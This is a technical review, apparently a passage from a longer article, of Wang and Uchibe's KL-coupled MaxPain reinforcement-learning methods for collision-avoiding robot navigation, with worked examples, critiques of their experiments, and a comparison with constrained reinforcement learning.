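The first objective rewards progress toward the goal and penalizes moves that the pain-avoiding policy ¬π− would be unlikely to make. A larger η makes the penalty smaller. If such a move has a KL of 5.9, the penalty is 0.59 when η+ is 10 and 0.0059 when η+ is 1,000.

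The original MaxPain calculates the pain value of a move as if the robot will make the worst possible choices afterwards. With klDMP's second objective, the calculation instead uses bad choices that stay close to what the reward-seeking policy would do, so pain near the robot's likely route counts for more than pain in a corner it has no reason to visit. Wang and Uchibe write that this objective keeps the pain-seeking policy differentiated from the reward-seeking one, but the penalty in their formula pulls the two together.

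### The policies and their update targets

The solutions have a simple form. Each policy is its reference multiplied by an exponential of its own values, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1 (∝ means "proportional to"):

- π+(a|s) ∝ ¬π−(a|s) exp(η+ Q+(s, a))
- π−(a|s) ∝ π+(a|s) exp(η− Q−(s, a))
- ¬π−(a|s) ∝ π+(a|s) exp(−η− Q−(s, a))

As before, η− is negative, so the last line favours actions with less pain. The values then move toward these targets:

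y+ = r+ + (γ+/η+) log Σ ¬π−(a′|s′) exp(η+ Q+(s′, a′))

y− = r− + (γ−/η−) log Σ π+(a′|s′) exp(η− Q−(s′, a′))

These are softDMP's mellow operators, except that the reference policy now weights the actions, which softDMP counts equally.

When Wang and Uchibe first present the targets, they write the references as ¬π−(a′|s) and π+(a′|s), with the current state s instead of the next state s′. This looks like a misprint, because the sum runs over actions in the next state and their neural-network version of the same targets uses s′. If a robot drove across open floor up to a wall, the printed version would weight the collision by how likely the reference was to go forward one square earlier, where going forward was harmless.

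SoftDMP can compute its policies directly from its values, but klDMP cannot, because each policy's formula contains the other policy. Each of klDMP's two neural networks therefore has one output for values and another for a policy, and training moves the policy output toward the policy given by the formula above. Older copies of the networks, updated at intervals, supply the references, which stay fixed between updates.

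### One round with two actions

In the state described earlier, driving forward has a reward value of 4 and a pain value of −3, while turning has a reward value of 3 and a pain value of −1. In this example, η+ is 1, η− is −1, and the reference starts out uniform.

The reward-seeking policy multiplies 0.5 by e^4 for going forward and by e^3 for turning, which gives a 73% chance of going forward after rescaling. The pain-avoiding policy uses the rescaled probabilities as its reference and multiplies them by e^−3 for going forward and e^−1 for turning, which lowers the chance of going forward to 27%. The pain-seeking policy starts from the same reference but multiplies by e^3 and e^1, which raises the chance to 95%.

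Now suppose that a move brings the robot into this state without any immediate reward or pain. With discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain, its targets are

y+ = 0.99 × log(0.27 e^4 + 0.73 e^3) = 3.35

y− = −0.9 × log(0.73 e^3 + 0.27 e^1) = −2.46

With uniform references, as in softDMP, the two values would be 3.58 and −2.19. The coupling lowers the reward value because the more rewarding action is also the more painful one. It makes the pain value worse because the reward-seeking policy is likely to take that action.

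The coupling also helps a robot that has not yet found the goal. Its reward values are all zero, so its reward-seeking policy is a copy of its reference, the pain-avoiding policy. In softDMP, the reward-seeking policy would still be random.

### What happens when the round repeats

The definitions are circular, since the reward-seeking policy depends on the pain-avoiding policy and the pain-avoiding policy depends on the reward-seeking one. Substituting one formula into the other, with the values held fixed, gives

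new π+ ∝ old π+ × exp(η+ Q+ + |η−| Q−)

This derivation is not in Wang and Uchibe's paper, but it uses only their formulas. Every round multiplies the policy by the same factor, so the action with the highest weighted sum of the two values becomes more likely relative to the others. Eventually it has all the probability, however small its lead in that sum.

In the example, the sum is 1 for forward and 2 for turning. The table shows the chance of going forward under each policy, with the pain target from the same calculation as before:

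| Round | Reward-seeking | Pain-avoiding | Pain-seeking | Pain target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 95% | −2.46 |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 88% | −2.19 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 50% | −1.41 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.2% | −0.90 |

By round ten, even the pain-seeking policy almost always turns, the less painful action, because its reference policy hardly ever goes forward. The pain target has shrunk to only the discounted pain of turning, so the pain value function no longer reflects the worst case. A hard min would give a target of −2.70. Making both η's ten times larger does not prevent this shrinkage, because the pain-seeking policy still reaches 50% in round four and only changes more abruptly before and after that round.

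In real training the values change, but each update moves a value only part of the way to its target, while the tabular version of klDMP recomputes its policies in full after every update. The policies can therefore concentrate on certain actions before the values are accurate. Suppose the robot has reached the goal several times along a wall and has had few collisions. The sum favours the wall route, so both policies concentrate on it. The pain backup then leaves out collisions that the robot could have on the way, so the pain that might have corrected the route never spreads.

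A similar loop appeared in *Distral*, an earlier method from DeepMind. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) trained several policies on different tasks and kept each one close to a shared policy that imitated them all. They point out that with a single task and only a KL penalty, the shared policy becomes a copy of the task policy, the penalty falls to zero, and the task policy eventually always takes the action with the highest value. To prevent this, they added a bonus for randomness, which in effect raises the reference to a power below 1. In the two-action example, with a power of one half on both references, the reward-seeking policy would settle at a 50% chance of going forward and the pain-avoiding policy at 12%.

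### Blending the references with random choice

Wang and Uchibe use a different remedy, which they call softening. They replace each reference with a blend:

softened reference = u × (1/n) + (1 − u) × reference

Here n is the number of actions and u is the uniform share, written ε in the paper. At u = 0 the references are the learned policies, and at u = 1 they are uniform, as in softDMP. In between, every action has a probability of at least u/n in each reference, so the updates always include every action.

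If u is 0.3 in the two-action example, the loop no longer pushes the probabilities to an extreme. The chance of going forward settles at 44% for the reward-seeking policy, 10% for the pain-avoiding policy and 86% for the pain-seeking policy. The pain target settles at −2.13, so it keeps most of the worst-case value.

Softening also limits the size of the penalty. With five actions and u = 0.3, KL can never exceed log(5/0.3), or about 2.8. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows the problems that can arise without such a limit when the reference policy imitates an expert. When the reference became nearly certain of its action, the KL penalty and the resulting policy updates could become extremely large, which made learning slow and unstable.

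Rudner and colleagues also warn that a floor on the reference's uncertainty stops the penalty from exploding, but doesn't stop the reference from pulling the agent toward bad actions in unfamiliar states. They got better results from references that became less certain the further the agent was from the expert's examples. Their agents chose continuous movements, while klDMP picks from a short list and fits its policies to a formula, so the exploding updates may not occur in klDMP. But the warning about unfamiliar states seems to apply, because klDMP uses the same u in a square the robot has crossed many times as in one it has never entered.

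### What remains of the separation

Without softening, the two channels could stop influencing the robot's choices separately. Once all the policies pick the same action, the mixing weight makes no difference, and the robot chooses by a weighted sum of reward and pain values, with η+ and |η−| as the scales, as in the simplest reading of the 2017 algorithm. This sum would protect the robot less than the original one, because its pain values no longer describe the worst case.

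With softening, how separate the values stay depends on η. In their main comparison of softened and unsoftened references, Wang and Uchibe set η+ to 1,000 and η− to −1,000. With these settings, if u is 0.3 and there are five actions, each target is within 0.003 of the target a hard max or min would give. A single update is therefore almost the same as in the original MaxPain, and the values stay nearly as separate.

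The coupling can still add up along a route. At these settings it penalises every move, by an amount ranging from about 0.0003 for a move that is very likely under the reference to 0.0028 for one that is very unlikely. Over ten moves, the difference comes to about 0.025. If the goal is worth 1 and the reward discount factor is 0.99, a detour of two moves reduces the discounted reward by at most 0.02, so the robot might take one to avoid a long stretch beside a wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same detour could reduce it by 0.19 near the goal, and the penalty would mostly affect the choice between routes of equal length.

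At smaller values of η, reward and pain mix much more, so the coupling could reduce the excess caution of the min backup. In the earlier two-step choice, action A leads to a choice between a harmless option and one worth −10, while action B always gives −1. Suppose the softened reward-seeking policy takes the painful option 5% of the time. With |η−| at 0.1, A has a pain value of −0.74, so the pain-avoiding policy correctly favours A over B if its reference policy gives them equal probability. With |η−| at 1,000, A is still worth about −9.

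Softening works against this benefit. With two options and u = 0.3, the reference takes the painful option at least 15% of the time, so A is worth at most −1.35. The agent would rate A above B only if u were below about 0.22. Adding harmless options would lower the minimum probability of the painful one, so the conflict is less severe in states with many safe moves.

### The grid-world experiments

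Wang and Uchibe first tested the coupling without the loop by freezing the two policies they had trained separately in the 9-by-9 U-maze and using them as references in a second round of value iteration. The reward-seeking policy hardly changed with a large η+, but it took increasingly conservative routes as they lowered η+. Lowering |η−| likewise made the pain-avoiding policy more like the reward-seeking one. This confirms that η controls how strongly each policy influences the other, but it does not test whether the two policies can safely learn together, because frozen references cannot harden.

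In the next experiment, a single agent learned both value functions at once, from the same goal reward of +1 and collision penalty of −0.1. Wang and Uchibe compared u = 0 (no softening) with u = 0.3, keeping η+ at 1,000 and η− at −1,000, and mapped the learned values and the squares the agent visited. Without softening, the references became overconfident early on, pain values failed to spread, and the agent took shortcuts that did little to avoid walls. At u = 0.3, both kinds of value spread further, the visits were more balanced and the agent moved more safely. The fixed-value derivation predicts the failure at u = 0 when the policies harden before the pain values have developed.

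They then varied the amount of softening, u, and the strength of the coupling, and measured path length and collision rate averaged over five runs. Softening improved the balance between short routes and few collisions throughout. Values of u from 0.3 to 0.6 shortened the routes faster during training while keeping collisions low, and the benefit was largest when a small η made the coupling strong. Wang and Uchibe conclude that partial softening works better than either fully learned or fully uniform references.

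The comparison with uniform references matters most for klDMP, because uniform references remove the coupling between the policies. If uniform references had worked as well as learned ones, learning them would have added nothing. The evidence that learned references help is limited to learning curves from small mazes, with no table of scores, so it is hard to say how much they help. Wang and Uchibe set η and u by hand and leave automatic adjustment to future work. A natural rule would be to start with a large u and lower it as the values improve, although the two-action example suggests that the policies would start to merge again if u reached zero.

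## Tests in robot navigation

In a grid-world, the agent knows which square it is on, and each move either takes it to a neighbouring square or leaves it where it was. A wheeled robot has to use its sensors to estimate how far it is from a wall, and the same command can take it to slightly different places. The navigation studies test whether two value functions still help under these conditions.

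### The robot and the mazes

When Wang and Uchibe tested softDMP in 2024, they reused the mazes, rewards, actions and network from the 2021 Deep MaxPain paper, so one description covers both studies.

The tests use a simulated Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot made for research and teaching, in a program called Gazebo. The robot has a colour camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A *fusion network* combines the image and the distances into one set of features, and the agent computes its action values from those. The goal is a red cylinder, which the camera can pick out by its colour, while the lidar is better suited to judging the distance to the walls.

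At each step the robot chooses one of five movements. Reaching the cylinder brings a reward of 5 and ends the run, and each collision brings a penalty of 0.5. One maze is U-shaped, one is T-shaped, and one has three rooms. Wang and Uchibe describe them as progressively harder, with longer routes, more obstacles and less obvious safe paths. The robot always starts from the same small area of the maze, and there are no reported tests in a maze where it had not trained.

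The studies measure how many moves the robot takes to reach the goal and how often it hits a wall. The two measures are related, because a robot that drives into a wall usually wastes the move. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper specifies whether the collision rate is per move or per run, which can change which robot looks safer. A robot that makes 40 moves and hits the wall 4 times has a rate of 10% per move. One that makes 80 moves and hits it 6 times has a lower rate, 7.5%, even though it had more collisions on its way to the goal.

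### Physical robots

Research on real robots with separate reward and punishment predates MaxPain. Okada's *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning* (2004) built on the two-part evaluation that he and his colleagues had introduced in 2001. He argued that combining positive and negative rewards into one number can force a trade-off between exploring and using what the robot already knows. He also cited 1999 work by Uchibe and colleagues, who made the reward multidimensional so that an agent could learn several functions at once.

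There is little evidence from physical robots for MaxPain itself. Ananth writes that MaxPain improves obstacle avoidance "for real-world robotics", but gives no figures or description of a trial. The remark probably refers to the 2021 study, which Ananth also cites. The abstract of *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* mentions only the grid-world and mountain car tests, despite the paper's title. The robot results from 2024 and 2026 all come from simulation.

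The method's main drawback is the number of collisions during training, which is easy to overlook in simulation. Suppose a robot makes 50 moves per run and hits a wall on 5% of them. After 1,000 training runs it has had 2,500 collisions, which do no damage in Gazebo but could wreck a real robot. A designer could train the robot in simulation and then transfer the learned values to the real machine. Their accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated images and distances match the real ones, and an error near a wall could cause an expensive collision.

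### SoftDMP in 2024

Wang and Uchibe compared softDMP with the original Deep MaxPain and with two methods with a single value function, DQN and soft Q-learning (SQL). DQN uses a hard max backup, and SQL uses the mellow operator. For SQL and softDMP, they tested η values of 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, making them negative for the pain side of softDMP. They ran five trials of each method in each maze.

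The results appear in graphs and text, without a table of values. In general, SQL had shorter routes and fewer collisions than DQN, as did softDMP compared with Deep MaxPain. Softening the backups therefore seems to help whether the algorithm uses one value function or two.

Neither comparison isolates the benefit of the second value function. The natural comparison for that is softDMP against SQL, where the paper is less clear. It concludes that the new methods outperformed DQN, SQL and Deep MaxPain, but SQL avoided collisions very well in the T-maze and the three-room maze when it used the plain mean (η at 0), which was its best setting in all three mazes.

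The choice of η also favours the softened methods. For each maze, the results shown for SQL and softDMP come from whichever of five settings did best there, while DQN and Deep MaxPain had only one setting each. Even if all five settings were equally good, the best of five averages would look better by chance. With five trials per setting, the expected advantage is about half the standard deviation between single trials. A fairer procedure would choose η using one set of trials and report results from another.

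### How one value function can keep a robot off the walls

A robot that moves at random often hits nearby walls, so a mean backup also spreads pain outward from the wall, though less far than a min backup does. This explains much of the SQL result, which seems surprising given the earlier argument for the min backup.

Take a straight wall with open floor beyond it, a penalty of −0.5 per collision and a discount factor of 0.9. The robot can move toward the wall, away from it or along it in either direction, or it can stop. Counting only the punishments, the values of the squares are:

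| Robot's square | Max backup | Mean backup | Min backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the wall | 0 | −0.52 | −5 |
| One move away | 0 | −0.25 | −4.5 |
| Two moves away | 0 | −0.12 | −4.05 |

With the mean, a robot that picks the highest-valued action has an incentive to stay a move or two away from the wall, without needing a second value function or a reversed policy. The pain also stays small compared with the +5 at the goal, so it is less likely to stop the robot from getting there.

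(The robot cannot have used the usual softmax rule with the same η to choose its actions, because it would then have wandered at random. Wang and Uchibe do not state which rule they used instead.)

The drawback is that the mean also shrinks the goal's value. In a corridor one square wide, the part of the value that comes from the goal falls by about half with each move away from it. Twenty moves from the goal, it is less than 0.00001, compared with 0.68 under a max backup with the same discount factor. The network has to distinguish between very similar values to find the way. This is consistent with Wang and Uchibe's 2026 finding that SQL with the mean was cautious and took longer routes.

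I think this is the most informative result in the robot studies. It suggests that much of the collision avoidance comes from a backup that carries pain beyond the square next to the wall, which a single value function can also use. Adding a second function allows different backups for reward and pain, such as a max that carries the goal's value across the whole maze and a mean that keeps the pain close to the walls.

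The 2024 study did not test that combination, because its settings always gave η the same size on both sides. Testing it would also require a different way of combining the reward and pain values. Under hard-max weighting, the reward-seeking policy would override a pain value of −0.52 anywhere within 225 moves of the last square before the goal, so the pain value function would have almost no influence. Adding the two values would avoid this problem, because a small pain value can still decide between two moves with similar reward values.

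### Different discount factors

DQN and SQL also used a discount factor of 0.9, while Deep MaxPain and softDMP used 0.99, which gives more weight to later rewards. This could account for part of the difference in collisions.

Suppose a DQN robot has learned its values perfectly. It can take a route that scrapes a wall once, on the next move, or a clean route that takes longer. The table shows the longest detour that is worth taking to avoid the scrape:

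| Length of the scraping route | Longest detour, discount 0.9 | Longest detour, discount 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 moves | 1 move | 10 moves |
| 10 moves | 2 moves | 11 moves |
| 20 moves | 12 moves | 12 moves |
| 30 moves | any length | 14 moves |

Near the goal, the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would scrape the wall to avoid two extra moves, while with 0.99 it would go a long way round. Thirty moves away, the goal's discounted value at 0.9 is only 0.24, which is less than the penalty for one collision. From there, the robot would not go to the goal at all if reaching it meant scraping the wall once.

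DQN with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore be a more useful baseline. It might be harder to train, since errors in the values also spread further, but without it readers cannot tell how much of Deep MaxPain's or softDMP's advantage comes from the second value function rather than from giving more weight to later rewards.

### klDMP in 2026

Wang and Uchibe tested klDMP in the same three simulated mazes, with five runs per method. They compared it with DQN, SQL and softDMP, but not with the original Deep MaxPain. All the methods used the same network to process camera images and lidar readings. In klDMP, training the value outputs adjusts the whole network, but training the policy outputs leaves the layers that process sensor data unchanged. This keeps early errors in the policies from disturbing what the network has learned about the maze.

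Every method learned to reach the goal. The paper again gives the results as graphs and descriptions:

| Method | Routes | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | Longest, especially in the three-room maze | Most frequent, especially in the three-room maze |
| SQL with the mean | Long and cautious | Consistently lower than DQN's |
| softDMP | Efficient | Fell quickly at first, but varied more in the three-room maze |
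| klDMP | Competitive | More stable than softDMP's |

DQN's long routes do not fit Wang and Uchibe's 2024 explanation that a max backup favours the shortest path regardless of danger. A robot that took shortcuts should have collided often but had short routes. The collisions may have lengthened the routes by wasting moves, or DQN may have learned the maze less well.

klDMP's advantage over softDMP is modest. Wang and Uchibe claim more stable collision rates, not faster learning, and klDMP was slightly slower in early training. If "stable" refers to the spread between runs, five runs per method are too few to establish a moderate difference. In a standard test of two spreads, one standard deviation would have to be about three times the other before chance became an unlikely explanation.

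The tuning was also uneven. Wang and Uchibe searched for the best η and the best uniform share u for klDMP, and chose 1,000 and 0.6. For softDMP they set η to 10,000, which they describe as the best value from their earlier work. But the best values for softDMP with two buffers in the 2024 paper were 100 or 1,000, depending on the maze, so softDMP may have run below its best. However, klDMP used one setting for all three mazes, which is a stricter test than choosing a new one for each.

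### Was the coupling strong enough to matter?

Wang and Uchibe suggest that klDMP was more stable because the two policies influence each other's learning. The settings make this explanation hard to accept, at least for the later part of training.

With u at 0.6 and five actions, each reference policy gives every action a probability between 0.12 and 0.52. At an η of 1,000, the reference can change the choice between two actions only if their reward values differ by less than about 0.0015. If klDMP kept the reward discount factor of 0.99 from 2024, one wasted move anywhere within 50 moves of the goal lowers the reward value by at least 0.03, about 20 times that threshold. The penalties for later moves also count, but they would outweigh one wasted move only if the robot went against the reference on more than 20 moves in a row.

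The coupling should therefore matter mostly when actions have nearly equal values. It has more influence early in training, when the reward values are still close to zero, but klDMP learned more slowly than softDMP during that period.

Other differences between the methods could explain the result. SoftDMP's η was ten times larger, so its policies switched much more abruptly when two values were close. klDMP's policy outputs change gradually, which may smooth the robot's behaviour even if the references contribute very little. Running klDMP with u set to 1, which removes the coupling, would help separate these explanations. The search for the best u may have included such a run, but Wang and Uchibe report only the best setting for the robot.

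### What "safe" means in these tests

In the abstract of *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour put "safer" in quotation marks. The same caution applies to the later work, because in all these studies "safer" means that the robot had fewer collisions than it did with another method, with no limit set on how many collisions are acceptable.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* starts from such a number. The designer gives the agent a reward r and a separate cost c, for example 1 for each collision, and sets a limit d. The agent then has to solve

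maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs and t counts the moves. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. Like MaxPain, it separates harm from reward, but the agent does not trade the two off at a fixed rate. It collects as much reward as it can within the limit.

A common way to solve the problem is to give the agent the combined reward r − λc and adjust the penalty λ during training:

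λ ← max(0, λ + β (C − d))

Here C is the agent's recent cost, and β sets how fast λ changes. The penalty rises when the robot's collisions exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it.

For example, at the junction described at the start, the narrow passage gives a discounted reward of 4.05 and 1.9 discounted collisions, while the wide corridor gives a reward of 2.95 and no collisions. If d is 0, the robot must always take the corridor. If d is 0.5, the best policy takes the passage on about 26% of runs and the corridor on the rest. The penalty λ should then hover around 0.58, the value at which the two routes are equally good. With a single reward signal, the designer had to find that threshold in advance.

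The difference is clearer if the designer raises the goal reward to 50. The constrained agent would then need a penalty of about 5.8, which it can find by itself, and it would still take the passage on 26% of runs. With hard-max weighting and the discount factors from the robot tests, the same change would put MaxPain's reward-seeking policy in control within 229 moves of the last square before the goal, even beside a wall.

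### Limits on expected cost

This kind of constraint limits only an average, so the robot in the example still scrapes the wall twice on about one run in four. A designer who wants to prevent even one catastrophic fall needs to limit the probability of a fall or forbid certain actions outright.

The robot may also exceed the limit early in training. If the penalty weight λ starts at zero, the robot initially has no reason to avoid collisions, and it will exceed the limit until λ has grown. To stay within the limit from the first move, it needs something more, such as a model of the environment or a policy that the designer already knows to be safe. Without that, a constrained agent also has to learn from its collisions.

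The constrained agent's cost function predicts how many collisions will follow under the policy the agent is using, and the designer can compare this estimate with the limit. The designer cannot determine from MaxPain's worst-case pain value whether the robot will have one collision or none.

If the agent has learned the pain value correctly with a hard min backup, the robot's expected discounted pain can never be worse than the pain value of its action. But this bound is loose. Beside a wall in the idealised grid, a value of −5 guarantees only that the robot will do no worse than hit the wall on every move from now on. A neural network's estimate may also be wrong, and then even this guarantee fails.

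Wang and Uchibe did not use a constrained method as a baseline in 2024 or 2026. When they discuss safe reinforcement learning in 2026, they cite two surveys of the field but no experiment that compares such a method with MaxPain. Their distinction between preventing failures and learning from them is reasonable, but a designer who wants a robot to reach a goal without hitting walls could use either approach.

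The comparison would be easy to run in the simulated mazes. A constrained agent could use the same camera, lidar and network, with its average number of collisions limited to the average that softDMP or klDMP reaches at the end of training. Researchers could then compare route lengths at the same level of safety. They should also count every collision during training, since that total determines whether either method could learn on a physical robot.
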